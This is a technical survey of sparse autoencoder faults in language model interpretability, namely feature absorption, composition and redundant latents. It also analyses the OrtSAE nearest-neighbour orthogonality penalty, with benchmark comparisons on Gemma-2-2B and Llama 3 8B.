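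If every feature has strength 1, leaving out "Latin" adds 1 to the squared error whenever Latin occurs, but removes λ from the L1 penalty. The merged latent reduces the penalty by 0.59λ on every red square. With λ at 0.1, and ignoring shrinkage, the loss rises by 0.9 for each occurrence of Latin and falls by 0.059 for each red square. The merged dictionary therefore has the lower loss if red squares are more than about 15 times as common as Latin. Lowering λ to 0.01 raises that ratio to about 170, but also weakens the pressure towards sparse codes that the SAE depends on.

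A fourth latent would let the SAE represent every feature in this example separately. But if redness and squareness vary in strength across red squares, one merged direction can't fit every red square. The SAE might then use the fourth latent for a second blend with different proportions, leaving "Latin" still missing. By this argument, a wider dictionary could fill up with slightly different combinations of common features before it represented the rare ones.

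### Absorption in a toy model

Chanin's team used data with known features to test whether training leads to absorption. They gave four features orthogonal directions in a 50-dimensional space. The first was present in 25% of inputs and the other three in 5% each. Each input was the sum of whichever features were present. They trained an SAE on these inputs, using four latents and an L1 penalty.

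When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. The researchers then made the second feature, still present in 5% of inputs, occur only together with the first. The first latent kept the correct decoder direction but did not activate when the second feature was present. The second latent's decoder direction became a blend of both features. The latents for the other two features were unaffected.

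At these frequencies, the first two features incur an average L1 penalty of 0.30 per input with separate latents, and 0.20 + 0.05 × 1.41 = 0.27 with absorption. Chanin and colleagues also give a proof, in which the reduction is larger because they let the second decoder direction grow longer than 1, but the conclusion still holds when its length is fixed at 1. The SAE learned two latents with a cosine similarity of about 0.71, even though it had the right number of latents and the true features were exactly orthogonal.

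When the parent's strength varied, the result was what Chanin and colleagues call partial absorption. With both features at strength 1, the parent's latent had a value of 0.22, compared with 1 when the parent occurred alone. With the child still at strength 1, the value fell to 0.12 when the parent's strength was 0.9, and to zero at 0.75. The child's latent supplied a fixed amount of the parent's direction, and the parent's latent supplied any remainder. Partial absorption also appeared when the child sometimes occurred without its parent. If this happened 5% of the time, the parent's latent fell to 0.67 when both were present.

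A BatchTopK SAE, which has no L1 penalty, also showed clear absorption in a similar test with 12 features.

### The "short" latent and the absorption score

Spelling gives researchers a hierarchy they can check in a real language model. Every token has a first letter, and Gemma-2-2B can name it when prompted with a few examples. Chanin's team looked for latents that represent first letters in an SAE with about 16,000 latents on layer 3 of the model.

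One latent seemed to represent "starts with S". As a classifier, it had an F1 score of 0.81, where 1 would mean no false positives and no misses. But it did not activate on the token "short", where a latent for the word itself activated instead. The "short" latent's decoder direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction found by a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on the model's activations), about a fifth of the first latent's similarity. However, the "short" latent was about five times as active as the first latent usually was, so it contributed a similar amount along that direction.

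The model also used that contribution. Setting the "short" latent to zero greatly reduced the model's preference for S over other letters. After the researchers removed the probe's direction from the latent, setting the latent to zero no longer had a significant effect.

Of 16,000 random directions in this space, the one nearest to a given direction would have a cosine similarity to it of about 0.08, so a similarity of 0.12 would hardly stand out in a list of overlaps. A dictionary can therefore look nearly orthogonal and still contain absorption.

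To measure how often this happens, Chanin and colleagues defined an absorption rate:

1. Train a linear probe to recognise each first letter from the model's activations.
2. Find the SAE's main latents for that letter. Start with the most useful one and add others as long as each raises the F1 score by more than 0.03. This step also measures splitting, because a letter with two main latents has probably split.
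3. Collect the tokens that the probe classifies correctly but on which all the main latents are silent.
4. For each of these tokens, estimate how much setting each latent to zero would lower the score of the correct letter relative to the others.
5. Count the token as absorbed if the most important latent leads the runner-up by at least 1.0 and has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe.
6. Divide the number of absorbed tokens by the number of tokens with that letter that the probe classifies correctly.

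Absorption appeared in every SAE tested, including hundreds on Gemma-2-2B and smaller sets on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Wider and sparser SAEs had higher rates, as the sparsity argument predicts. The metric is conservative because it misses partial absorption and cases in which several latents share the parent's direction. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has copied the letter to the position where it answers.

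Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a suite of eight tests for SAEs, extended the measure to cover all three of these cases. Chanin and colleagues describe how such an extension can work. It replaces step 4 with each latent's share of the activation's component along the probe direction *d*<sub>probe</sub>:

$$s_i = \frac{f_i(x)\,(d_i \cdot d_{probe})}{x \cdot d_{probe}}$$

A token counts as absorbed if the main latents together supply at most a set share of the component and a few other latents together supply more than another set share. Suppose these limits are 0.2 and 0.5. If the "starts with S" latent supplies 0.1 of the component and the "short" latent supplies 0.8, the token counts as absorbed. The original rate would not count it because the main latent is weakly active. This version works at every layer and runs faster, but it no longer checks that the model uses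 the absorbed direction.

A low score on either version can be misleading. Chanin's team found that SAEs with a high L0 tend to learn first-letter latents with few misses but many false positives. Because these latents miss few tokens, few tokens can count as absorbed, even though the latents are poor classifiers. Both versions also test only spelling, so they do not directly measure absorption in hierarchies of meaning, such as "pig" and "mammal".

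### Taking latents apart with a meta-SAE

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* introduced the meta-SAE, a second SAE trained on the decoder directions of the first, to test for composition. If a "red square" latent is a blend, the meta-SAE should be able to rebuild the latent's direction from a "red" part and a "square" part that also occur in other latents.

The researchers trained a meta-SAE on the latent directions of a GPT-2 SAE with 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents, called meta-latents, and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for science, famous people, space, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A latent for the Android operating system broke down into ones for mobile phones, operating systems and, less obviously, Californian cities.

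In a test of the decompositions, GPT-4o-mini read descriptions of a latent's parts and picked the matching latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of a much smaller SAE trained directly on GPT-2. Replacing each meta-latent's direction with the most similar one from such an SAE made reconstruction only slightly worse. This suggests that many latents in the large dictionary combine things that a small dictionary represents separately.

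The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so its decompositions are incomplete. A baseline for random directions would make this figure easier to interpret. A meta-SAE is also trained to be sparse, so its own latents may combine several features.

Decomposing a latent can't distinguish composition from absorption. Einstein was a scientist, so "scientist" is a parent of "Einstein", and an "Einstein" latent that had absorbed "scientist" would decompose in the same way as a composed one. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to check which latents are active on which inputs, and whether the model has an "Einstein" feature beyond the sum of its parts.

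Jin and colleagues use a simpler measure of composition, the average nearest-neighbour similarity. It takes little compute, but exact duplicates raise it even more than blends do.

### Clusters of overlapping latents

The clustering coefficient, a measure from network science, shows whether overlapping latents form groups. To compute it for a dictionary, researchers can link each pair of latents whose cosine similarity exceeds a threshold. A latent's coefficient is the share of pairs of its neighbours that are linked to each other. Averaging over all latents gives a coefficient for the dictionary.

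Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes as six orthogonal directions, and two latents are linked if their cosine similarity exceeds 0.4. A dictionary with six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, has no links. If the dictionary instead has nine latents, one for each combination, then "red square" and "red circle" are linked, because they share a component and have a cosine similarity of 0.5. "Red square" has four neighbours: the two other red shapes and the two other squares. Two of the six pairs of neighbours are linked, so its clustering coefficient is 1/3. In a group of near-copies, all the neighbours are linked to each other, so the coefficient is 1.

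The clustering coefficient can miss an isolated blend. If the dictionary contains only "red", "square" and "red square", then "red square" has two neighbours that aren't linked to each other, so its coefficient is 0 even though its similarity to each is 0.71. The coefficient also depends on the threshold for linking latents. It is therefore more useful for finding large families of related latents than for counting faults.

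### Matches between dictionaries

Another way to look for redundancy is to compare two dictionaries and count the latents in one that have no close match in the other. If a larger dictionary only repeated or divided what a smaller one contained, most of its latents should have a match.

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* used a cosine similarity of 0.7 as the threshold for matching latents between GPT-2 SAEs. Between SAEs of the same size, 94% of latents had a match, a far higher share than in Paulo and Belrose's stricter test on other SAEs.

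In a comparison of two SAEs, 657 of the larger one's 1,536 latents had no close match among the smaller one's 768. One of these latents responded to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest counterparts in the smaller SAE had a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.3.

A latent in the larger SAE with no match in the smaller one could represent something new or a new blend of old features. Stitching tests this by adding latents from the larger SAE to the smaller one and measuring the reconstruction error. Latents whose similarity to the closest latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7 tended to reduce the error, so they carried information that the smaller SAE lacked. Adding all of them reduced it by almost 10%. Latents above the threshold tended to increase the error, because the SAE then represented the same thing twice. For SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, the threshold was about 0.4 instead.

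Extra latents therefore don't all go to new combinations of common features, contrary to what the crowding-out argument might suggest. But among the latents with a match in the smaller SAE, some closely resembled several of its latents at once, as composition would produce. Growing a dictionary seems to add both new features and new combinations of existing ones.

### Redundancy within a dictionary

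In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) evaluated more than 600 SAEs and made the most extensive count of near-duplicate latents. They treated two latents as redundant if their decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. They also ranked latents by dominance, the average share of an input's total activation that a latent accounts for.

Redundancy was concentrated in the latents that contribute most. In the median SAE, latents in the most dominant quarter of the dictionary averaged 1.64 times as many redundant partners as active latents overall. The pattern appeared in 71.5% of SAEs. A count over the whole dictionary can therefore understate the redundancy that someone will encounter when studying the most active latents on a passage.

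Many of these pairs are not exact duplicates. In an SAE on Pythia-160M, one latent responded to definite articles and another to possessives such as "whose". Their decoder directions had a cosine similarity of 0.74, but their encoder weights had a similarity of only 0.21. In a sample of text, the first was active 316 times, the second 57 times, and both together only 7 times. Zhang and Wang added each decoder direction to the model's activations where neither latent was active. The two directions changed the model's predictions in nearly the same way, with a cosine similarity of 0.94 between their effects.

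In this pattern, which they call sharding, several latents contribute the same direction in different contexts. It resembles splitting, except that the contexts need not be natural subdivisions of the feature. For instance, a "colour" feature might be divided by sentence structure. In 21.5% of all pairs with similar decoder directions, the two latents were active in largely separate places. In another 15.3%, one latent was active almost only where the other was, which Zhang and Wang consider compatible with absorption. But full absorption also makes the two latents active in separate places, because the parent's latent is inactive wherever the child's is active. Some of the 21.5% could therefore be absorption, so sorting pairs by where they are active doesn't fully separate the faults.

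Pan and colleagues report that about 15% of latents in standard TopK SAEs are redundant. That figure depends on how similar two latents must be to count as duplicates, and their poster gives no threshold. They also point out that duplicates can distort interpretability scores. The two "-ing" latents score 0.56 and 0.57, and both count in the average although the second adds nothing.

Their remedy, denoising training, leaves the dictionary's design unchanged. During training, they apply dropout, which sets randomly chosen entries to zero, and the SAE has to reconstruct the original activation from the damaged version. A second reconstruction term joins the usual loss:

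$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \alpha\,L_{aux} + \beta\,\lVert x - \hat{z} \rVert^2$$

Here *L*<sub>aux</sub> is an auxiliary loss, *ẑ* is the reconstruction from the damaged input, and α and β weight the two added terms.

Pan's team tested this on Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M with three measures of diversity. Feature coverage is the share of directions in a reference collection that have a close match in the dictionary. Semantic volume measures how widely the latents' written descriptions spread out after a language model turns them into vectors. Effective rank measures how evenly a set of vectors fills the available dimensions, and equals *n* if the vectors spread equally over *n* dimensions. All three measures rose with dropout, reconstruction improved, and interpretability scores did not fall.

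These results show greater variety in two small models, but none of the three measures can be used to tell which fault became rarer. Semantic volume, for example, would rise if an SAE replaced a duplicate latent for "red" with one for "red square".

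## The OrtSAE penalty on nearest neighbours

### A proposal from 2024

The standard losses have no term for overlap between latents. In an early 2024 essay, *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, Demian Till suggested adding the sum of the absolute cosine similarities of all pairs of latents to the training loss. Till also argued that merged latents crowd out rare features.

The penalty would apply to decoder directions, because encoder weights also have to keep a latent inactive when other features interfere. In the earlier "red square" example, the merged latent's encoder weights are at right angles to those of "red" and "square", so a penalty on encoder similarity would miss the overlap, even though the merged latent's decoder direction has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each of theirs.

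Till also proposed two ways to check whether the penalty brings an SAE closer to the model's own features. One is to compare reconstruction with and without the penalty. If the model's features are nearly orthogonal, the penalty should reduce accuracy only slightly, and the SAE should find features that an ordinary one misses. The other is to look for the separate parts of merged latents. Bricken's team had found a latent for the word "the" in mathematical prose. A penalised SAE ought to have one latent for "the" and another for mathematical prose, and their directions should roughly add up to that of the merged latent. Till warned that too heavy a penalty could stop the SAE from learning features whose directions really are similar.

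One reader of the essay ran a quick trial on a component of a one-layer language model, using 8,192 latents in 512 dimensions. The penalty was the sum of the average similarity over all pairs, the average nearest-neighbour similarity and the highest similarity. The SAE trained with the penalty had a slightly worse reconstruction score than the one without it (0.828 against 0.846), despite using slightly more latents (an L0 of about 18 against 17). Its similarities bunched around 0.05 and 0.3, which nobody in the discussion could fully explain. The reader did not report whether merged latents had become rarer.

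The computation needed to compare every pair was a more serious obstacle. A dictionary of 100,000 latents has 5 billion pairs, and the penalty would require comparing all of them at every training step. Till's first idea was to train the latents in batches and freeze each finished batch, but every new batch would still have to be compared with all the frozen ones. Another suggestion was to keep a list of each latent's closest neighbours and update it only occasionally.

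The discussion also moved towards penalising each latent's similarity to its nearest neighbour instead of the average over all pairs. This makes sense because the average hardly changes even when half of a dictionary duplicates the other half. However, a latent can have more than one close neighbour. Another reader compared a GPT-2 SAE with random directions and found that the SAE had higher similarities even for the 10th and 100th nearest neighbours.

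*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) describes an SAE trained with a related penalty, meant to discourage redundancy such as several latents for "dog". The penalty pushes the encoder weights of each top-level latent towards right angles with the decoder directions of the others. When they are at right angles, adding one latent's direction to an activation does not change how strongly the other latents respond. The penalty also greatly reduced the number of dead latents.

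### How OrtSAE computes its penalty

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *OrtSAE*, made a nearest-neighbour penalty affordable for large dictionaries. OrtSAE is a BatchTopK SAE with one extra term in its loss. At each training step, the procedure for a dictionary of 65,536 latents is as follows:

1. Shuffle the latents and deal them into 8 chunks of 8,192.
2. Within each chunk, compute the cosine similarity of every latent's decoder direction with the 8,191 others, and keep only the highest value for each latent.
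3. Square these values.
4. Average them over the latents in each chunk, and then over the chunks.
5. Multiply the result by 0.25 and add it to the loss.

With *K* chunks *C*<sub>1</sub>, …, *C*<sub>K</sub>, the penalty before weighting is

$$L_{orth} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{|C_k|}\sum_{i \in C_k}\Big(\max_{j \in C_k,\; j \neq i}\cos(d_i, d_j)\Big)^2$$

The computation grows linearly with the dictionary because the chunk size stays fixed. Each latent is compared only with the 8,191 others in its chunk, so doubling the dictionary doubles the number of comparisons, whereas without chunks it would quadruple them. For 65,536 latents, using 8 chunks reduces the number of cosines from about 4.3 billion to 540 million, counting each pair in both orders.

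In exchange, the penalty misses most pairs at any one step, since two given latents share a chunk only about once in eight steps. That is still often enough to matter over a full training run. Korznikov's team trained on 500 million tokens in batches of 2,048, or about 244,000 steps, so each pair shared a chunk roughly 30,000 times.

When a latent's nearest neighbour is in another chunk, the penalty applies to the closest latent in its own chunk. A latent is more likely to share a chunk with at least one of many close neighbours than with a single duplicate. In the earlier dictionary of nine colour-and-shape combinations, "red square" had four neighbours with a similarity of 0.5. If those nine latents were part of a large dictionary, "red square" would share a chunk with at least one of the four on 41% of steps, compared with 12.5% for a single duplicate.

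The chunks only determine which pairs of latents the penalty compares. They do not depend on meaning, and "red" and "square" may share a chunk at one step and not at the next. Sharing a chunk does not affect which latents can be active together.

Squaring gives very similar pairs a larger share of the penalty: a similarity of 0.8 contributes 0.64 and a similarity of 0.1 only 0.01. But the force that separates two directions depends on how fast the penalty falls as they turn. If the angle between them is θ, the penalty term is cos²θ, and its slope has size

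$$\left|\frac{d}{d\theta}\cos^2\theta\right| = |\sin 2\theta|$$

The penalty pushes two latents apart hardest when their directions are at 45 degrees to each other. Their cosine similarity is then 0.71, the same as between an evenly blended latent and either of its parts. The push weakens as the directions become parallel, so the penalty pushes a pair at 0.99 apart no harder than a pair at 0.14. It would not push exact duplicates apart, although it could start to separate them if they differed even slightly. The penalty is therefore better suited to separating blends from their parts than to separating near-copies.

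The effect of the 0.25 weight depends on the size of the activations. Reconstruction error grows with activation size, while the penalty depends only on angles, so the same weight has a weaker effect in a model with larger activations unless the experimenter rescales them first.

### From three latents to 65,536

The penalty is meant to discourage latents that combine other latents' features, as in the red-square example. Suppose an SAE has three latents, all in one chunk, with directions (1, 0, 0) for "red", (0, 1, 0) for "square" and (0.71, 0.71, 0) for "red square". Each latent's highest similarity to another is 0.71, which squares to about 0.5, so the penalty, which is the average of these squares, is also about 0.5. If the third latent instead represents an unrelated feature such as "Latin", with direction (0, 0, 1), all the similarities are 0 and so is the penalty.

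At a weight of 0.25, the penalty adds 0.125 to the merged dictionary's loss on every input. In the earlier calculation with λ at 0.1, merging saved 0.059 on each input that contained a red square, which would not make up for the penalty even if every input contained one. The dictionary with "Latin" now has the lower loss no matter how rare Latin is.

The OrtSAE penalty is an average over latents, so its effect is much weaker in a large dictionary. If "red", "square" and "red square" were the only overlapping latents among 65,536, their overlap would add less than 0.000006 to the loss per input. This is larger than the reduction in loss from merging "red" and "square" into one latent only if fewer than about one input in 10,000 contains a red square. The threshold is even lower when OrtSAE compares latents only within random chunks, because the three latents often land in different chunks.

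By the same arithmetic, the penalty acts most strongly on rare latents. Reconstruction error contributes a gradient to a latent's direction only on tokens where the latent is active, which at an L0 of 70 is about 0.1% of tokens for the average latent. The penalty applies at every step, however rarely the latent is active. It can also have a large effect where different dictionaries reconstruct almost equally well, and the differences between SAEs trained from different seeds suggest that this is common.

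### Why opposite directions escape

OrtSAE uses the signed cosine similarity, while Till proposed its absolute value. A latent's exact opposite has a similarity of −1, the lowest possible, so it is not picked as the nearest neighbour. With absolute values, the pair would receive the largest possible penalty.

*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) gives a good reason not to penalise such pairs. Sun's team studied latents active on more than 10% of tokens, which many researchers had suspected were training artefacts. Many of these latents came in pairs with almost opposite decoder directions and almost opposite encoder weights. The team scored each latent by the highest product of its encoder similarity and its decoder similarity with any other latent. Most latents active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. Two identical latents could also produce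 such a score, but the team found no such pairs.

One pair of latents in Gemma-2-2B tracked the model's uncertainty about the next token, and other pairs tracked a token's position in a sentence or paragraph. These quantities vary in both directions along a line, so the SAE uses a pair of latents for each. When Sun's team removed the subspace of these frequent latents from the activations and trained a new SAE, almost no frequent latents appeared, so the activations themselves seem to be the cause. A penalty on absolute similarity would discourage the SAE from representing both ends of the line. The SAE design in *AbsTopK* (Zhu et al., 2026) is built around such two-way features and needs only one latent for both ends.

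### Reconstruction and overlap on Gemma-2-2B

Korznikov's team ran their main experiments on layer 12 of 26 in Gemma-2-2B, with eight values of L0 from 25 to 130. They compared OrtSAE with ReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs. *Learning Multilevel Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* introduced the Matryoshka SAE, which is trained to reconstruct the input from its first latents alone and again from each larger nested set. Every SAE had 65,536 latents and was trained on the same tokens in the same order.

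The penalty reduced accuracy very little. OrtSAE explained slightly less variance than BatchTopK and about 2 percentage points more than Matryoshka. When the researchers put the reconstructions back into the language model, its prediction loss at an L0 of 70 was 2.5319 with OrtSAE, 2.5312 with BatchTopK and 2.5321 with Matryoshka, compared with 2.4533 for the unaltered model. The differences among the three are negligible. At an L0 of 40, OrtSAE's loss of 2.5646 was closer to BatchTopK's 2.5623 than to Matryoshka's 2.5786.

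This result is encouraging by Till's reconstruction test. If features with very similar directions were common and important, pushing the dictionary's directions apart should have hurt reconstruction more. But the test is lenient. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) later found that SAEs whose directions had to stay near random starting points reconstructed activations almost as well as fully trained ones.

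OrtSAE's average nearest-neighbour similarity was 2.7 times lower than the BatchTopK SAE's and 1.5 times lower than the Matryoshka SAE's, not far above the 0.09 expected of random directions. The penalty targeted this similarity, so the result mainly confirms that training worked. Written descriptions predicted the activity of OrtSAE's latents about as well as they did for the other SAEs. In practical tests, OrtSAE was better than BatchTopK at removing spurious correlations and otherwise performed about the same.

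The composition score is the share of variance in the decoder directions that a meta-SAE explains, so a lower score suggests less merging. At an L0 of 70, OrtSAE scored 0.06 lower than BatchTopK, a reduction of about 15%, and about the same as Matryoshka. The meta-SAE had 16,384 latents for 65,536 directions. It could explain about 25% of the variance by copying a quarter of the directions exactly, even if no two directions had anything in common, so a score's distance from 0.25 is more informative than its distance from zero. Random directions would also score close to 0.25, so a low score cannot establish that the latents match features of the language model.

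OrtSAE's latents also formed fewer clusters than BatchTopK's. The clustering coefficient depends on the similarity threshold for linking latents, so Korznikov and colleagues compared the SAEs at equal densities of links, using ten different thresholds. OrtSAE's coefficient was again close to Matryoshka's.

### The latents that only OrtSAE has

To find out whether the penalty makes room for new features, Korznikov's team compared the OrtSAE and BatchTopK dictionaries at an L0 of 70. They called a latent unique if its similarity to every latent in the other dictionary was below 0.2. About 5,900 of OrtSAE's latents (9%) were unique, compared with about 1,000 of BatchTopK's (1.5%). The paper's abstract describes this result as "9% more distinct features", but 9% is the share of OrtSAE's latents that are unique, not an increase in the number of features.

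The crowding-out argument predicts this asymmetry. If an ordinary SAE uses many latents for blends of features, those latents will still resemble their component features in the penalised dictionary, while the latents freed by the penalty can represent features the ordinary SAE lacks. But a dictionary of random directions would score even higher on this measure. A random direction in 2,304 dimensions almost never reaches a similarity of 0.2 with any of 65,536 others, so nearly all the latents in such a dictionary would count as unique. To show that the extra latents represent new features, researchers would need to examine what those latents respond to and whether the model uses them.

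Paulo and Belrose found that retraining with a different seed also changes the dictionary. Comparing two BatchTopK SAEs trained with different seeds, using the same threshold of 0.2, would help separate this effect from the effect of the penalty.

Korznikov's team also ran a search similar to Till's for the parts of merged latents, rebuilding BatchTopK directions as sparse sums of OrtSAE directions. One BatchTopK latent was active only on the token "Queen", and its direction was nearly the sum of two OrtSAE directions, one for the token "Queen" and one for titles and royalty. A latent for "jaw" broke down into directions for "jaw", the mouth and the token "aw", and a latent for "module" broke down into directions for "module", parts or segments, and complex systems.

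These examples make it plausible that OrtSAE separates some blends. But they are favourable cases, because the researchers considered only reconstructions with a similarity above 0.95 in which every part contributed noticeably. How many of the 65,536 latents break down this cleanly matters more than a few good examples. The "Queen" case also concerns only the directions, so it doesn't show whether OrtSAE's royalty latent is active on the word "Queen". If absorption occurred, that latent would be inactive there.

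### Absorption figures that disagree

OrtSAE also reduced absorption, but the size of the reduction at layer 12 is uncertain. Korznikov's team report that at an L0 of 70, OrtSAE's absorption score was 0.17 (65%) lower than BatchTopK's, which implies scores of about 0.09 for OrtSAE and 0.26 for BatchTopK. In their experiments on the number of chunks, however, OrtSAE scored between 0.15 and 0.20 at the same layer and L0, which would be only about 24 to 43% below a baseline of 0.26.

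The abstract of the ICLR 2026 version of *OrtSAE* still gives the 65% figure. The more precise results for layer 20 show a reduction of 57% in Gemma-2-2B and 53% in Llama 3 8B, so about half is a safer estimate.

### Smaller chunks and training time

The number of chunks affects both the strength of the penalty and the compute it requires. Korznikov's team tried 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 chunks on layer 12. Explained variance stayed at 0.77 to 0.78 throughout. Average nearest-neighbour similarity rose from 0.10 with 4 chunks to 0.20 with 64, where any two given latents fall in the same chunk only about once in 64 steps. Composition and absorption also rose slightly, but they remained below the BatchTopK and ReLU scores. The method does not need a precise number of chunks, although using more chunks separates the directions less.

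The researchers also tried computing the penalty only at every fifth step, with five times the weight. The results differed from the original by 1 to 2%, and they give training times for this version alone:

| SAE | Training time in minutes | Relative to BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 325 | 1.00 |
| OrtSAE, every fifth step, 64 chunks | 340 | 1.04 |
| OrtSAE, every fifth step, 8 chunks | 361 | 1.11 |
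| Matryoshka | 373 | 1.15 |

With 8 chunks and the penalty computed every fifth step, training took 36 minutes longer than without the penalty. If all the extra time came from the penalty, computing it at every step would add about 180 minutes, or 55%. The shorter 340-minute time requires 64 chunks, the setting with the highest similarity. The abstract, including the ICLR version, says that OrtSAE avoids "significant computational overhead". That is fair for the version that computes the penalty every fifth step, but probably not for the original.

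The advantage over Matryoshka is also smaller than the paper's main text suggests. Korznikov's team report a 50% training overhead for Matryoshka there, but the overhead in their timings is 15%. The faster OrtSAE, with 8 chunks, saves 12 minutes out of 373.

### Less overlap but more absorption

Korznikov's team repeated the comparison on layer 20 of both Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3 8B, at an L0 of 70. Lower is better for every metric except explained variance.

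| Model | SAE | Explained variance | Nearest-neighbour similarity | Composition | Absorption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | ReLU | 0.784 | 0.549 | 0.527 | 0.371 |
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 0.843 | 0.354 | 0.490 | 0.220 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Matryoshka | 0.811 | 0.148 | 0.349 | 0.015 |
| Gemma-2-2B | OrtSAE | 0.836 | 0.112 | 0.340 | 0.095 |
| Llama 3 8B | ReLU | 0.704 | 0.517 | 0.413 | 0.490 |
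| Llama 3 8B | BatchTopK | 0.769 | 0.327 | 0.461 | 0.148 |
| Llama 3 8B | Matryoshka | 0.722 | 0.149 | 0.323 | 0.022 |
| Llama 3 8B | OrtSAE | 0.762 | 0.107 | 0.316 | 0.070 |

OrtSAE's explained variance is only 0.007 lower than BatchTopK's in each model, and it does better on every measure of overlap. Its composition scores are about 31% lower, which is twice the reduction at layer 12.

In Gemma-2-2B, OrtSAE has lower nearest-neighbour similarity than Matryoshka (0.112 against 0.148) but more than six times the absorption (0.095 against 0.015). In Llama 3 8B, it again has lower similarity but about three times the absorption. This suggests that overlapping directions are not the only cause of absorption, since OrtSAE's directions are more separate in both models.

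*Feature Hedging* (2025) explains that absorption depends on the encoder as well as the decoder, because the encoder switches the general latent off. The OrtSAE penalty has no term for the encoder, so it can discourage absorption only through the component of the general direction in the specific latent's decoder direction.

That trace can be very faint. In Chanin and colleagues' example, the "short" latent had a similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction, about the same as the average nearest-neighbour similarity in OrtSAE. The closest of 8,191 random directions would typically have a similarity of 0.08. By the slope formula, the push on a pair at 0.12 is about a quarter of the maximum and only 1.5 times the push on a pair at 0.08. The penalty also acts on the pair only if the two latents share a chunk and at least one is the other's nearest neighbour there.

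This may explain why the penalty removed only about half of the absorption. It pushes hardest where the general and specific features are about equally strong, and much less where the specific feature is far stronger.

Matryoshka SAEs have no term for similarity, yet they almost eliminate absorption in these tests. Their first latents must reconstruct the input without help from later ones, so a general latent among them has to activate even when a later, more specific latent could cover its part. The lower similarity between their latents is a by-product. The trade-off is worse reconstruction, with OrtSAE explaining 2.5 percentage points more of the variance in Gemma-2-2B and 4 points more in Llama 3 8B.

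## Related concepts with similar directions, and selective penalties

### Dogs, cats and the "animal" part

OrtSAE's penalty pushes each latent's decoder direction away from its nearest neighbour's, based only on the angle between them. The main objection is that a language model may give related concepts similar directions. The penalty would then push the latents for those concepts apart, just as it does redundant latents, until they no longer match the directions the model uses.

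Suppose that "dog" is the sum of an "animal" part and a dog-specific part, and "cat" is the sum of the same "animal" part and a cat-specific part. If the three parts are orthogonal and equally strong, "dog" and "cat" have a cosine similarity of 0.5, or an angle of 60 degrees. If a penalty forces their latents to right angles and each turns by the same amount, each ends up 15 degrees away from its concept's direction. To reproduce a "dog" vector of length 1 exactly, the SAE then has to activate the "dog" latent at 0.97 and the "cat" latent at 0.26, so the "cat" latent would be weakly active whenever "dog" is present.

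The usual reply is that the shared part can have its own latent. With one latent for "animal", one for the dog-specific part and one for the cat-specific part, the SAE reproduces both concepts exactly using orthogonal directions. The dictionary also has a separate latent for what dogs and cats have in common.

However, this arrangement needs two active latents for each dog instead of one and raises the L1 penalty from 1.41 to 2, so the sparsity penalty discourages it. The dog-specific latent also has a similarity of only 0.71 with the model's "dog" direction, so anyone steering the model to write about dogs would have to add the "animal" latent as well. The reply also works only if the similar features have one direction in common. Features spaced around a circle are similar to their neighbours but have no shared part to remove.

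The objection therefore depends on how models arrange related concepts. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that groups of SAE latents that tend to occur together also lie close together in space, far more than they would if their directions were random. This fits the first premise, but it describes latents rather than the underlying features. Composition and absorption both give co-occurring latents a shared component, even when the features are orthogonal.

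### Hierarchical orthogonality and whitening

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, proposed a geometry in which the reply would work. They studied unembedding vectors. A model has one of these for each token in its vocabulary, and it predicts the next token by comparing its final activation with all of them. From the vectors of the words that belong to a concept, they built a vector ℓ for the concept itself. For a parent and child such as "animal" and "mammal", they derived

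$$\ell_{animal} \cdot (\ell_{mammal} - \ell_{animal}) = 0$$

The vector for "mammal" is thus the vector for "animal" plus a part at right angles to it, which distinguishes mammals from other animals. The two vectors are not orthogonal. Their cosine similarity is the length of "animal" divided by the length of "mammal", which is 0.71 if the added part is as long as "animal". If models follow this geometry, the objection's first premise is true, because all animals share a component. The objection can still be answered, because one latent can represent "animal" and others can represent the added parts. The added parts of siblings such as "dog" and "cat" may still overlap with each other.

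Park's team tested these relations in Gemma-2B, using the noun hierarchy in the WordNet database. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* bases its design on the same geometry, giving each general concept a latent and a separate small subspace for the concept's possible values.

However, Park and colleagues measured angles after whitening, a transformation that rescales the space so that the vocabulary's vectors vary equally in every direction. If γ(*y*) is the unembedding vector of token *y*, its whitened version is

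$$g(y) = \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1/2}\,(\gamma(y) - \mathbb{E}[\gamma])$$

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues argue in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (2025) that whitening makes the result almost inevitable. Their example has a vocabulary of six letters in six dimensions, where whitening makes all six vectors orthogonal. They invent a category called "blegg" that contains a, b and c, and a subcategory called "lant" that contains only a. If a category's vector is the average of its members' vectors, "blegg" is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0, 0, 0) and "lant" is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). The difference between them is orthogonal to "blegg", even though the categories are arbitrary.

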